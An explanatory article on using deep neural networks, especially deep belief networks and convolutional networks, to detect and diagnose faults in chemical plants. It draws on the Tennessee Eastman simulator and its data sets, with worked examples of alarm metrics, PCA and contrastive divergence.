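# Deep learning for fault detection in chemical plants, and the problem of explaining its decisions

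## Faults in chemical plants and the simulated plant used to test detectors

In process engineering, fault detection and diagnosis means noticing when a plant has left normal operation and finding out what went wrong. A large chemical plant records hundreds of temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, far more than a person can watch. Over the past decade, much of the research has been on deep neural networks, which learn from recorded examples to raise an alarm and name the fault. *Intelligent Condition Monitoring of Industrial Plants* (Ahang, Charter and colleagues, 2024) lists average scores from 83% to above 99% for recurrent networks alone, though the scores do not all measure the same thing. These networks output a label and a number but no reasons, and an operator who acts on a wrong label can make a bad situation worse. There is still dispute over how far such labels can be explained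 and whether operators need an explanation before they rely on them.

### Fault, failure, diagnosis and root cause

*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, the glossary of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of at least one characteristic property of a system from its standard condition. For example, the valve that supplies cooling water to a heat-producing reactor may begin to stick. Its stem doesn't move when the controller changes its signal slightly, then jumps once the signal has changed enough. The plant still runs with this fault. A failure is a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its work, as when the valve seizes and the reactor loses its cooling.

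Operators in the control room see only symptoms, such as a reactor temperature that starts to swing. The root cause is the physical event that started the deviation, in this case the valve stem beginning to stick, not the sensors that show it.

Fault detection means deciding whether the plant is in a normal or a faulty state. The meaning of fault diagnosis varies more. IFAC defines it as determining the kind, size, location and time of the fault, but most deep-learning work uses a much less demanding definition. Montesuma, Mulas and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process*, take diagnosis to mean determining which fault has occurred, and treat it as choosing one label from a fixed list. Under this definition, a classifier can diagnose a fault by outputting "sticking reactor valve" without estimating how badly the valve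 sticks. If the true fault is not on the list, every fault label the classifier can give is wrong.

### How a control loop hides a fault

In a control loop, a controller adjusts a valve to keep a sensor's reading at a target value. If the cooling water arrives warmer than usual, each litre carries off less heat and the reactor temperature rises. The controller then opens the valve further, which increases the flow of water and brings the temperature back down. Eventually the temperature trace looks as it did before, and the only lasting sign of the change is that the valve is further open.

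*The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE*, a guide for statisticians to the simulated plant described below, gives an example. The plant ran normally for 144 hours, then for another 108 after a change in the inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Two control charts each combined five variables into a single measure of distance from normal. On the chart of the controlled variables (reactor pressure, level and temperature, and two other levels), only a few points crossed the limit, and an analyst could easily have judged the plant healthy. The chart of the manipulated variables, the settings that the controllers adjust, clearly exceeded its limit because the controllers had increased the flow of reactor cooling water to compensate.

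A detector therefore has to read the valve settings as well as the sensors. This makes root causes harder to identify, because the setting that changes most may belong to a valve that is working properly. When a valve sticks, the control loop compensates less well because the controller acts through that valve, but the fault shows up in much the same sensor readings and valve settings. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, list seven faults that act directly on the reactor and find that three variables had most of the influence on a classifier's decisions about such faults: reactor temperature, cooling-water outlet temperature and the cooling-water valve setting.

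### Who or what acts when a plant deviates

Control loops correct most deviations without the operator's help. If a reading still crosses a preset limit, an alarm sounds and the operator takes over, looking for the cause, cutting the feed or starting a spare pump. An independent shutdown system, with its own sensors and valves, stops the process at a dangerous limit regardless of what the controllers and the operator are doing. Standards grade this system's reliability in safety integrity levels. Researchers usually propose fault classifiers as an addition to the alarms. A classifier is meant to give the operator an earlier or more specific warning while there is still time to act, and it does not control any valves.

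### The Tennessee Eastman Process

Faults are rare in real plants, and few companies would cause them on purpose, so most of this research uses a simulation called the Tennessee Eastman Process. Downs and Vogel, who worked for the Tennessee Eastman Company, published it in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (1993) as a test for control schemes. They modelled it on a real process but altered the components, reaction rates and operating conditions.

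The plant has five main units and eight chemical components, which go by the letters A to H. Gases A, D and E enter a reactor, where they meet C and form two liquid products, G and H:

- A + C + D → G
- A + C + E → H
- A + E → F
- 3D → 2F

F is an unwanted by-product, and B is an inert gas that enters with the feed. All four reactions give off heat and are irreversible. A condenser cools the reactor's output, and a separator splits it into vapour and liquid. A compressor returns most of the vapour to the reactor, while a purge releases some to keep B and F from building up. The liquid goes to a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product.

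Without control, the plant soon reaches one of its shutdown limits, such as a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, give 3.16 hours as the longest possible uncontrolled run from the standard starting point. Practically all fault data therefore come from a plant under control, where the controllers can mask a fault's effects. Research groups have also used different control schemes, so a fault with the same number may look different in two papers.

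The simulated plant has 41 measured variables, XMEAS(1) to XMEAS(41), and 12 manipulated ones, XMV(1) to XMV(12). Studies normally leave out XMV(12), the speed of the reactor's stirrer, and use the other 52. The standard files hold one sample every three minutes. Of the measured variables, 22 have a new reading in every sample. The other 19 are chemical analyses that update every 6 or 15 minutes, with a delay of the same length. Some studies drop these analyses. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022), for example, uses only the other 33 variables.

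Downs and Vogel defined 20 faults, and a 21st joined them later.

| Faults | Type | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Step | Feed composition (1, 2); temperature of feed D (3); cooling-water temperature at the reactor (4) and condenser (5); loss of feed A (6); pressure loss in the supply of C (7) |
| 8–12 | Random variation | Feed composition (8); temperature of feeds D (9) and C (10); cooling-water temperature at the reactor (11) and condenser (12) |
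| 13 | Slow drift | Reaction rates |
| 14, 15 | Sticking | Cooling-water valve of the reactor (14) and condenser (15) |
| 16–20 | Originally undisclosed | 16 to 18 affect heat transfer in the stripper, reactor and condenser |
| 21 | Constant position | A valve stays fixed at its steady-state setting |

Faults 1 to 12 are changes in what flows into the plant. Most of them would be disturbances in IFAC's vocabulary, meaning unknown inputs that act on a system, and the simulator's code labels all 12 as disturbances. The fault-detection literature calls everything on the list a fault. The sticking reactor valve, our running example, is fault 14.

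### The main data sets

"Tennessee Eastman data" can mean at least four things. The original files come from the Large Scale Systems Research Laboratory at the University of Illinois, which Richard Braatz directed. They contain one training run and one test run for normal operation and for each of the 21 faults. One run per fault is very little data for training a deep network. Each training file has 480 rows and each test file has 960. In the test runs, the fault begins after 160 samples, or eight hours.

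Rieth, Amsel and colleagues, in *Additional Tennessee Eastman Process Simulation Data for Anomaly Detection Evaluation*, supplied 500 training runs and 500 test runs for each of faults 1 to 20, each run with its own random seed. The fault starts one hour into a training run and eight hours into a test run, but the dataset labels every row of the run with the fault number. Unless the user corrects for this, a sixth of the test samples labelled faulty come from normal operation.

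Bathelt and colleagues revised the simulator in 2015. When the old code was run in modern software, its random disturbances depended on the choice of numerical solver, so two groups with otherwise identical settings could get different data. The revision fixed this, let users set the random seed and scale each fault from 0 to 100% of full size, and added eight faults, numbered 21 to 28. Its fault 21 is a random variation in the temperature of feed A and is unrelated to fault 21 in the Illinois files.

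Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn (2021) used that simulator to produce the largest of the collections, described in *An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset for fault-detection and decision support systems*. It covers 28 faults in six operating modes, which differ in the ratio of G to H and in the production rate. Montesuma and colleagues count 84,000 single-fault runs in it. Each run lasts 100 simulated hours, with the fault introduced at hour 30, unless the plant shuts down first. The simulator lacks the noise and irregular faults of real plants, as *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) points out, and this limits all four collections.

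### Counting alarms

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize two faults, fault 14 (a sticking reactor valve) and fault 11 (random variation in the reactor's cooling-water temperature), and someone tests it on two runs of 960 samples. The counts are invented.

| True state | Output "normal" | Output "fault 14" | Output "fault 11" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 304 | 6 | 10 | 320 |
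| Fault 14 | 80 | 600 | 120 | 800 |
| Fault 11 | 40 | 200 | 560 | 800 |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal samples that the model flags as faulty, here 16 of 320, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of faulty samples that the model flags as faulty, even if it names the wrong fault. It is 90% for fault 14 (720 of 800 samples) and 95% for fault 11. The diagnosis rate is the share of samples of a given fault that the model labels correctly. It is 75% for fault 14 and 70% for fault 11.

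Papers abbreviate both the detection rate and the diagnosis rate as FDR, so readers have to check which one is meant. The meaning of "false alarm rate" can also vary. Ahang and colleagues give a formula for it that, with the terms as they define them, calculates the share of faulty samples that the model classifies as normal. For fault 14 in the table, that formula would give 10%.

A false alarm rate of 5% sounds modest. At one sample every three minutes it comes to 24 false flags a day.

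### Principal component analysis as the baseline

Engineers monitored plants statistically long before deep learning, most often with principal component analysis (PCA), and new methods are still commonly compared with it. PCA needs data only from normal operation. The 52 variables of a working plant do not vary independently (when a valve opens, a flow rises and a temperature falls), so normal samples fill only a thin slab of the 52-dimensional space, and PCA finds that slab.

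The analyst first scales every variable to mean 0 and variance 1 and computes the covariance matrix of the normal data. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of variables, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along one direction. The analyst keeps the *a* directions with the largest variance as the columns of a matrix P. A new scaled sample x has the coordinates t = Pᵀx along those directions, and two statistics describe it:

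$$T^2=\sum_{i=1}^{a}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad \mathrm{SPE}=\lVert x-PP^{\mathsf T}x\rVert^2$$

T-squared measures how far the sample lies from the centre within the slab, relative to the usual spread in each direction. The squared prediction error (SPE, or Q in some papers) measures how far the sample lies outside the slab. The analyst uses normal data to set a limit for each measure, and a sample above either limit raises an alarm. Since both measures can raise false alarms, the analyst has to split the allowed false alarm rate between them, for instance 2.5% each for a total of at most 5%.

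A two-variable example shows the difference between T-squared and SPE. The signal to a cooling valve and the resulting water flow have a correlation of 0.9. The main direction, in which both rise or fall together, has variance 1.9, and the leftover direction has variance 0.1. On a day with warm cooling water, both variables might be 3 standard deviations high. The load is unusual, but the flow still matches the signal, so T-squared is 18/1.9, or about 9.5, and SPE is zero. If the valve sticks, the signal might be 1.5 standard deviations high and the flow 1.5 low. Neither value is unusual alone, and T-squared is zero, but SPE is 4.5, compared with a normal average of 0.1.

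PCA in this form does not label the fault, although a contribution plot can show how much each sensor contributes to either statistic. It also does not account for the order of samples. Dynamic PCA partly corrects this by appending earlier samples to each one, so including one previous sample increases the number of columns from 52 to 104.

PCA's performance depends heavily on *a*, the number of directions kept. Sun, Paiva and colleagues (2019) tested it on the Illinois files in *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. With 12 directions, it flagged every sample of fault 14 and at least 98% for seven other faults, but only 33% for fault 5 and 25% for fault 19. When they kept all 52 directions, which leaves only T-squared, detection rose to 100% for fault 5 and 96% for fault 19. This is probably because SPE adds up the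 leftover directions without weighting them, so noise in the others can hide a small shift in a direction that normally varies very little.

On the revised simulator, by contrast, PCA with 22 directions detected none of the simulated faults in *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025). The paper attributes this to control loops, which bend the normal data into a curved surface that a flat slab fits badly. Yet the best network Sun and colleagues found for the Illinois data was linear, which suggests that those data are not very curved. Differences in simulator version and fault size may explain the conflicting results. Whatever the cause, a PCA score from one paper is a poor baseline for a network in another.

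### Why faults 3, 9 and 15 are nearly undetectable

Faults 3 and 9 alter the temperature of feed D, and fault 15 is the sticking condenser valve. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (Li and Shao, 2021) gives the usual reason for leaving these faults out of a test, which is that they cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, PCA with 12 components flagged between 7% and 11% of the samples from these faults, hardly more than the 5% it flagged in normal operation. The control system compensates for them. Fault 14 is the same defect as fault 15 in a different valve, yet it is trivial to detect. Fault 15 is probably so much harder to detect because the condenser valve seldom has to move much.

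The three faults do seem to change something in the data, so "undetectable" is slightly too strong. With all 52 directions, PCA flagged 15% to 27% of the samples at much the same false alarm rate, though one test run per fault is thin evidence. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) notes that PCA can detect all three when combined with a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations over time, but only long after the fault has begun.

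Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag these three faults. Many papers treat them as hard cases that a better model should detect. Sun and colleagues argue that the operator has nothing to do when the control system compensates for a fault on its own, so the ideal detection rate equals the false alarm rate, and a higher rate teaches operators to distrust the alarm. That seems right for a slightly warm feed, but it is less convincing for the condenser valve in fault 15, because a maintenance crew would want to know about the problem before the valve seizes.

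## Deep belief networks as fault classifiers

PCA can detect a fault, but it can't identify which fault it is. A neural network trained on labelled examples can do both if normal operation is one of the labels. The deep belief network was one of the first deep networks that researchers used this way on the Tennessee Eastman Process. It is a stack of two-layer networks called restricted Boltzmann machines. According to *Fisher Discriminative Sparse Representation Based on DBN for Fault Diagnosis* (2018), Smolensky first proposed these machines, and they became prominent after Geoffrey Hinton stacked them in 2006.

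### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which come to represent patterns in the data. In the basic version, every unit is either on (1) or off (0). A connection with weight w_ij links each visible unit i to each hidden unit j. The machine is called "restricted" because units in the same layer are not connected. Each unit also has a bias, a number that makes it more or less likely to be on, regardless of the states of the other units.

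The weights and biases give an energy to every combination of visible states v and hidden states h:

$$E(v,h)=-\sum_i a_i v_i-\sum_j b_j h_j-\sum_{i,j} v_i w_{ij} h_j$$

Here a_i and b_j are the biases of the visible and hidden units. The word "energy" comes from statistical physics and has nothing to do with heat or power in the plant. A positive weight lowers the energy when both of its units are on, and combinations with lower energy are more probable:

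$$P(v,h)=\frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible combinations, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the visible units hold a known sample. Turning on hidden unit j lowers the energy by b_j + Σ v_i w_ij. The other hidden units make no difference to this amount, because no connection links them to unit j. The odds of "on" against "off" are therefore e raised to that amount. The same reasoning works in the other direction, which gives two conditional probabilities:

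$$P(h_j=1\mid v)=\sigma\Big(b_j+\sum_i v_i w_{ij}\Big),\qquad P(v_i=1\mid h)=\sigma\Big(a_i+\sum_j w_{ij}h_j\Big)$$

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A computer can calculate a whole layer in one pass, upwards from the data to the hidden units or downwards from the hidden units to a reconstruction of the data.

### Contrastive divergence, with one update by hand

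Training should raise the probability that the machine assigns to the recorded samples. For each weight, the best direction of change is the difference between two averages of the product v_i h_j. The first average is taken with real data in the visible units, and the second over the machine's own distribution of all combinations of unit states. Computing the second average exactly is infeasible for a plant, because 52 visible and 50 hidden units have 2^102 combinations, or about 5 × 10^30.

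Hinton's contrastive divergence replaces the impossible average with a single trip down and up again:

1. Put a sample v in the visible units, compute each hidden unit's probability p_j, and switch the unit on or off by a random draw with that probability.
2. From these hidden states, compute the visible probabilities v′. This is the reconstruction.
3. From the reconstruction, compute the hidden probabilities p′_j.
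4. Change each weight by Δw_ij = η(v_i p_j − v′_i p′_j), where η is the learning rate.

Take a machine with two visible units, one hidden unit, weights (0.5, −0.5), zero biases and a learning rate of 0.1. The sample is (1, 0). The hidden unit receives 0.5, so its probability of being on is σ(0.5) = 0.622. Say the draw switches it on. The reconstruction is then σ(0.5) = 0.622 for the left input and σ(−0.5) = 0.378 for the right. Going up again, the hidden unit receives 0.5 × 0.622 − 0.5 × 0.378 = 0.122, which gives a probability of 0.531. The weights change by

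$$\Delta w_1=0.1\,(1\times0.622-0.622\times0.531)=+0.029$$

$$\Delta w_2=0.1\,(0\times0.622-0.378\times0.531)=-0.020$$

If the draw had left the hidden unit off, the changes would have been +0.037 and −0.025. Some programs skip the draw and pass the probability 0.622 downwards, which gives changes of +0.032 and −0.022.

This machine has only eight combinations of states, so we can compute the true gradient exactly. It would have changed the weights by +0.030 and −0.019, very close to the shortcut's result. The new weights raise the probability of the sample (1, 0) from 32.1% to 32.5%. Training updates the biases by the same kind of rule and repeats the step over many samples until the reconstructions stop improving.

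### Why sensor readings need different visible units

A unit limited to 0 and 1 can't represent a reactor temperature, which can take any value within a range. The simplest fix is to rescale each variable so that its lowest recorded value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, and then treat the result as the probability that the unit is on. This is crude, because a fault may push a reading outside the recorded range and produce an impossible probability such as 1.2. The spread of a binary unit also depends entirely on its mean. At a mean of 0.5, its standard deviation is always 0.5, whereas a well-controlled temperature may hardly move from its midpoint.

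Gaussian visible units avoid both problems. For variables scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the energy becomes

$$E(v,h)=\tfrac12\sum_i (v_i-a_i)^2-\sum_j b_j h_j-\sum_{i,j} v_i w_{ij} h_j$$

The formula for the hidden units stays the same, but each visible unit, given the hidden states, now follows a normal distribution with mean a_i + Σ w_ij h_j and variance 1. Only the lowest machine in a stack needs such units, since the machines above it receive values between 0 and 1. *Capturing High-Discriminative Fault Features for Electronics-Rich Analog System via Deep Learning* uses this version to diagnose faults in two analog filter circuits from their raw output signals, because condensing the signals into a few features beforehand loses information.

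A hidden unit could detect the stuck cooling valve from the PCA example with a weight of +1 on the valve signal, −1 on the water flow, and a bias of −2 (invented values). On the day with warm cooling water, both variables are 3 standard deviations high, so their contributions cancel and the unit has only a 12% probability of being on. When the valve sticks, the signal is 1.5 standard deviations high and the flow is 1.5 low, which raises the probability to 73%. PCA captures the same mismatch in SPE, but the hidden unit's response levels off at 0 and 1 rather than growing in proportion. A further layer can combine many such responses into patterns that a flat slab cannot describe.

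### From single machines to a classifier

The network in *A Hybrid Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Strategy for Chemical Processes* (2021), for example, takes the 52 Tennessee Eastman variables, passes them through hidden layers of 50, 50, 30 and 20 units, and ends in 22 outputs, one for normal operation and one for each of 21 faults. It has about 7,600 weights, very few by the standards of deep learning. Building a network of this kind takes two stages.

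The stage without fault labels is called pretraining. Contrastive divergence trains a machine with 52 visible and 50 hidden units on the plant data. The machine's weights are then fixed, and each sample passes through it to produce 50 hidden probabilities, which become the visible data for the next machine. This repeats one layer at a time until the top hidden layer is trained.

Fine-tuning brings in the names. The engineer adds an output layer, usually a softmax, which converts its 22 inputs z_k into shares that sum to 1:

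$$P(\text{label }k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

For a sample from a run with the sticking reactor valve, the target is 1 for fault 14 and 0 for the other labels. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights in all layers together. After this, the model runs as an ordinary feedforward network, without sampling or reconstruction. The Boltzmann machines contributed only the starting weights.

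Pretraining needs no labels, so a real plant could use years of ordinary, unlabelled records for it. This is arguably its most attractive feature for industry. The 2021 network does not take advantage of it, because its pretraining and fine-tuning use the same training set.

### What pretraining solved, and why it became optional

Before 2006, networks with many layers were very hard to train because of the vanishing gradient problem. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the sigmoid as it passes back through each layer, and that slope is never more than 0.25. Five layers reduce the signal to at most 0.25^5, or about a thousandth of its original size, unless large weights compensate. The weights in the lowest layers, which receive the sensor data, therefore barely changed from their random starting values. Pretraining gave these layers useful weights before training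 on labelled data, so backpropagation only had to refine them.

Ewuzie, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Interpretable Deep Learning Fault Diagnosis in Complex Chemical Processes*, credit Hinton's method with overcoming this problem. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019), a review of work on the bearings of rotating machines, describes the result as one of the first effective deep-learning algorithms. In one study it covers, a deep belief network identified the bearing fault correctly in 94.38% of cases, against 66.88% for a support vector machine and 63.13% for a conventional neural network on the same data. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the extra layers. In another study from the review, single deep belief networks mostly scored around 80%, and a weighted combination of several reached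 96.95%, which suggests that results can vary a good deal between networks.

Later networks manage without pretraining because researchers found more direct ways to train deep networks. Rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, have a slope of 1 wherever they are active, so they do not shrink the error signal at each layer. Better rules for choosing random starting weights keep signals at a similar scale from layer to layer, and batch normalization rescales them during training. For example, in *Industrial Process Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis Based on Temporal Attention*, Mu, Luo and colleagues used labels from the start to train a recurrent network on Tennessee Eastman data, with Xavier initialization (one of those rules), batch normalization and the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight. Larger labelled data sets,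 such as the collection by Rieth and colleagues, probably helped too, because they reduce the need to learn from unlabelled samples.

### Early results on the Tennessee Eastman Process

Zhang and Zhao (2017), in *A deep belief network based fault diagnosis model for complex chemical processes*, applied the method to the Tennessee Eastman Process. According to Ewuzie and colleagues, the model has a separate deep belief network for each state of the plant and uses mutual information to extract features. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent and, unlike a correlation, also registers curved relationships. Because the model is split by state, an engineer can add a newly understood fault by training one more network and leaving the existing ones alone, although the part that chooses between them would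 still need retraining.

*Fisher Discriminative Sparse Representation Based on DBN for Fault Diagnosis* (2018) used the deep belief network only to extract features and left the decision to another method. For each of the 22 states, that method learns a "dictionary" of typical patterns from the features. To classify a new sample, it tries to rebuild the sample's features from a few patterns in each dictionary and picks the state whose dictionary leaves the smallest error. Part of the motivation was safety. The paper argues that support vector machines have no mechanism for rejecting a sample that fits no class, which limits their use in nuclear and chemical plants. It also describes its results as more interpretable than those of traditional monitoring. An engineer can see how well each state accounts for a sample, but the patterns consist of network features rather than temperatures and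 flows, so they do not show what in the plant looks wrong.

The same paper dismissed convolutional networks as unsuitable for process data because they suit images and not time series. Work by Wu and Zhao, also from 2018, contradicts this. They arranged the variables and time steps in a grid and applied a convolutional network, which reached 88.2% accuracy according to *A Fault Diagnosis Model for Complex Industrial Process* (2022).

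*Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* reviewed the deep-learning work on the simulated plant up to 2020 and concluded that this work had not significantly improved diagnosis of faults 3, 9 and 15, which PCA also misses. Pretraining is unlikely to help, because it favours the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and a temperature shift that the controllers have almost cancelled accounts for very little.

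### Keeping the raw data in view

The same reasoning applies to any faint sign of a fault. Each layer compresses its input, and because pretraining uses no labels, nothing in it favours a small shift that marks a fault over a large swing that doesn't. Once a layer has lost the shift, fine-tuning has to recover it by changing the lower layers, which pretraining was supposed to make unnecessary.

*A novel deep learning based fault diagnosis approach for chemical process* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2020) proposes an "extended" deep belief network to retain useful information that compression between layers may discard. Each restricted Boltzmann machine above the lowest receives the raw data as well as the hidden features from the machine below. With 52 variables and 50 hidden features, the next machine would have 102 visible units instead of 50. A further version accounts for how the process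 changes over time. On Tennessee Eastman data, the extended network extracted better features and classified faults better than the ordinary one across several network sizes. This is consistent with compression losing useful information, but the extended machines also have more weights, which could explain some of the gain.

In *A Method of Fault Diagnosis Based on DE-DBN*, Wang, Zhang and Deng (2018) tuned the settings of a deep belief network with differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly combines good candidate solutions and keeps the improvements.

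### Removing noise before classification

The 2021 network adds a wavelet filter and a penalty term to the standard design. The filter cleans the sensor readings before they reach the network. The penalty applies during fine-tuning, and an iterative procedure sets its strength automatically. Training was slower with the penalty but settled at a lower error, whereas training without it oscillated or even diverged.

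The filter splits a series of readings into even- and odd-numbered samples, predicts each odd sample from its even neighbour, and stores the prediction error as "detail". It then adjusts the even samples to carry the smooth trend. In the simplest version, neighbouring readings of 120.4 and 120.6 °C have a detail of 0.2 and a trend value of 120.5. If the detail is below a threshold, the filter treats it as noise and sets it to zero, so both readings become 120.5. The filter can split the trend again in the same way, and three levels of splitting worked best for the Tennessee Eastman data.

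*A Hybrid Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Strategy for Chemical Processes* reports that, with both additions, the average diagnosis rate over 21 faults was 96.21% and the false positive rate was 3.0%. On 17 selected faults, diagnosis took an average of 33.65 minutes, or about 11 samples, which was faster than with a convolutional network.

The 96.21% average is hard to reconcile with other methods' results on faults 3, 9 and 15. Even if the network made no mistakes on the other 18 faults, it would have to label more than 73% of the samples from these three correctly to reach that average. The filter may have uncovered a weak signal. But the 2021 study also pooled the 31,700 samples in the Illinois training and test files and split them 4 to 1. Samples from the same run therefore ended up in both the new training set and the new test set, which can inflate a score.

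The 3.0% false positive rate is also puzzling. The paper defines this rate separately for each label, as the share of samples from all other states that wrongly receive that label. With 22 states of roughly equal size and fewer than 4% of samples mislabelled, the average should be around 0.2%. The 3.0% is probably a different measure, perhaps the share of normal samples that the network flags as faulty. If so, that would mean about 14 false flags a day.

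A second test used a unit that removes acid gases (hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide) from natural gas. The gas rises through a tower while a liquid absorbent, a solution of methyldiethanolamine in water, flows down and takes up the acid gases. The paper calls this a real chemical process, but the data came from HYSYS, a commercial process simulator. The researchers monitored five variables and introduced four faults:

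- a slow rise in a heat exchanger's inlet temperature to 31 °C
- a slow dilution of the absorbent from 48% to 8% methyldiethanolamine
- an increase in gas flow from 5,202 to 7,000 kmol per hour
- a 10% reduction in the opening of the tower's outlet valve

They added noise of various strengths to the simulated readings. Averaged over the noise levels, the network diagnosed 93.75% of samples correctly with the wavelet filter and 77.1% without it, so the filter removed nearly three-quarters of the errors. It also cut the false positive rate from 2.98% to 0.537% and the time to diagnosis by an average of 4.4 minutes, but it made almost no difference for the increase in gas flow. This comparison is better evidence for the filter than the Tennessee Eastman result, because both versions were tested on the same faults and noise. However, wavelet filters remove this kind of random noise most easily.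 Real sensors also drift, stick and drop out, which smoothing does little to correct.

### Limits of the method

*A Hybrid Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Strategy for Chemical Processes* acknowledges three weaknesses. One is that training takes a long time, partly because of the iterative penalty procedure. This is mostly an inconvenience, since a plant rarely trains its model and a trained network of this size runs almost instantly.

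The network also misclassifies fault types that were absent from its training data, partly because the softmax layer's outputs always add up to 1 over the listed states, however unfamiliar the sample is.

The remaining weakness is that deep belief networks make poor use of time, and the paper concedes that convolutional networks have a clear advantage here. A standard deep belief network classifies each set of 52 readings on its own. But a sticking valve shows up mainly as a sequence of stalls and jumps, and any single set of readings from that sequence may look normal. Engineers can feed in a window of past samples, as in dynamic PCA, but a window of 20 samples would raise the number of inputs from 52 to 1,040. With 50 hidden units, the lowest layer would grow from 2,600 weights to 52,000, and it would have to learn the same jump separately for every position in the window.

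Deep belief networks can outperform models that handle time better, at least on individual faults. Mu and colleagues compared one with Gaussian units with three other networks, including their own recurrent model. The recurrent model did best overall, but the deep belief network had the highest detection rate for fault 17, which affects heat transfer in the reactor.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

*Research Progress on Data-Driven Industrial Fault Diagnosis Methods*, a May 2025 review, still lists deep belief networks among the commonly used deep-learning methods for industrial faults. New work on the Tennessee Eastman Process seems to favour other designs. In *Can Focusing on One Deep Learning Architecture Improve Fault Diagnosis Performance?*, Neto, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) built on a convolutional network and discussed recurrent networks, autoencoders and transformers as the alternatives.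 Ewuzie and colleagues (July 2026) cite deep belief networks as earlier work but use an autoencoder and a recurrent network themselves. The same paper describes a recent fault classifier for the simulated plant that pretrains a stack of autoencoders, instead of Boltzmann machines, one layer at a time before fine-tuning.

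## Convolutional, recurrent and other deep networks

Most of the networks that replaced deep belief networks take a series of consecutive samples as input instead of a single sample. This helps with faults such as a sticking valve, which show mainly in how the readings change over time. Twenty consecutive samples cover an hour of operation and form a table of 52 rows and 20 columns, or 1,040 numbers. Convolutional networks, recurrent networks, autoencoders and transformers each process such a table differently.

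### Cutting a run into windows

In *Three-layer deep learning network random trees for fault detection*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure of sliding a window of width w along the recorded run in steps of s samples. A run of N samples gives (N − w)/s + 1 windows, rounded down. One Illinois test run of 960 samples gives 941 windows of 20 samples if s is 1, but only 48 if the windows do not overlap. Overlap supplies far more training examples, but when s is 1, each window adds little new information because it shares 19 of its 20 samples with the next. Lu and colleagues recommend choosing w and s by experiment, because a wide window includes irrelevant history and requires more computation.

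Some windows straddle the start of a fault. *A Compact CNN-Transformer Model for Robust Fault Diagnosis in Large-Scale Chemical Processes* (Pal, Ray and colleagues, 2026) labels each of these windows with the state that fills most of it. Because the windows hold 50 samples, the label stays normal for about the first 75 minutes of a fault, and a network that reproduced the labels perfectly would identify every fault more than an hour late.

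### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the table. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds the products and a bias, and passes the sum through a rectified linear unit. In an invented example, the reactor valve stalls and then jumps, and the scaled outlet temperature of the cooling water goes 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 turns this series into 0, 0, 2, 2, 0. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the exact time of the jump matters less. The network uses the same three weights at every position in the window, unlike a deep belief network.

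Filters usually span several variables as well as several samples. *Enhanced CNN with Global Features for Fault Diagnosis of Complex Chemical Processes* (Lu and Al-Wahaibi, 2022) uses filters of three variables by three samples. On the 52 × 20 table, 16 of these would produce 16 maps of 50 × 18 numbers, and pooling in 2 × 2 blocks would shrink each map to 25 × 9. A fully connected layer then combines the remaining 3,600 numbers, and a softmax layer converts the result into a share for each label. In the smallest network that Lu and Al-Wahaibi built, for 50 variables, the filters account for 160 of 347,880 parameters, and nearly all the others are in the fully connected layer.

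Wu and Zhao's network, which reached 88.2% in *Deep convolutional neural network model based chemical process fault diagnosis* (2018), was of this kind. It also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the others can't rely on them. Ahang and colleagues count the network among the first convolutional networks for the Tennessee Eastman Process and give the 88.2% as an average over 20 faults. They caution that it depends heavily on recorded examples of faults and is not very effective for processes with thousands of variables.

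### The arbitrary order of the sensors

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring rows in a plant's data table may be unrelated, because the rows follow the numbering of the variables. Reactor temperature is in row 9, the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water in row 21, and the setting of the cooling valve in row 51. These three variables matter most for faults in the reactor, and a filter three rows high cannot cover any two of them at once. Each further layer of such filters adds two rows to the span, so without pooling, a single unit would need 21 layers to cover rows 9 to 51. The fully connected layer combines all the rows, but by then the filters and pooling have discarded much of the detail.

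Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network*, found 14 pairs with a correlation above 0.7 among 22 continuously measured variables. An earlier group had searched for the best order by trying the possibilities, but 22 variables can be arranged in about 10²¹ orders. Li and colleagues instead grouped correlated variables by hierarchical clustering, which gives the same groups whatever the original order. They then applied dilated filters, which skip rows. With a dilation rate of 4, three weights span nine rows instead of three, with no extra computation.

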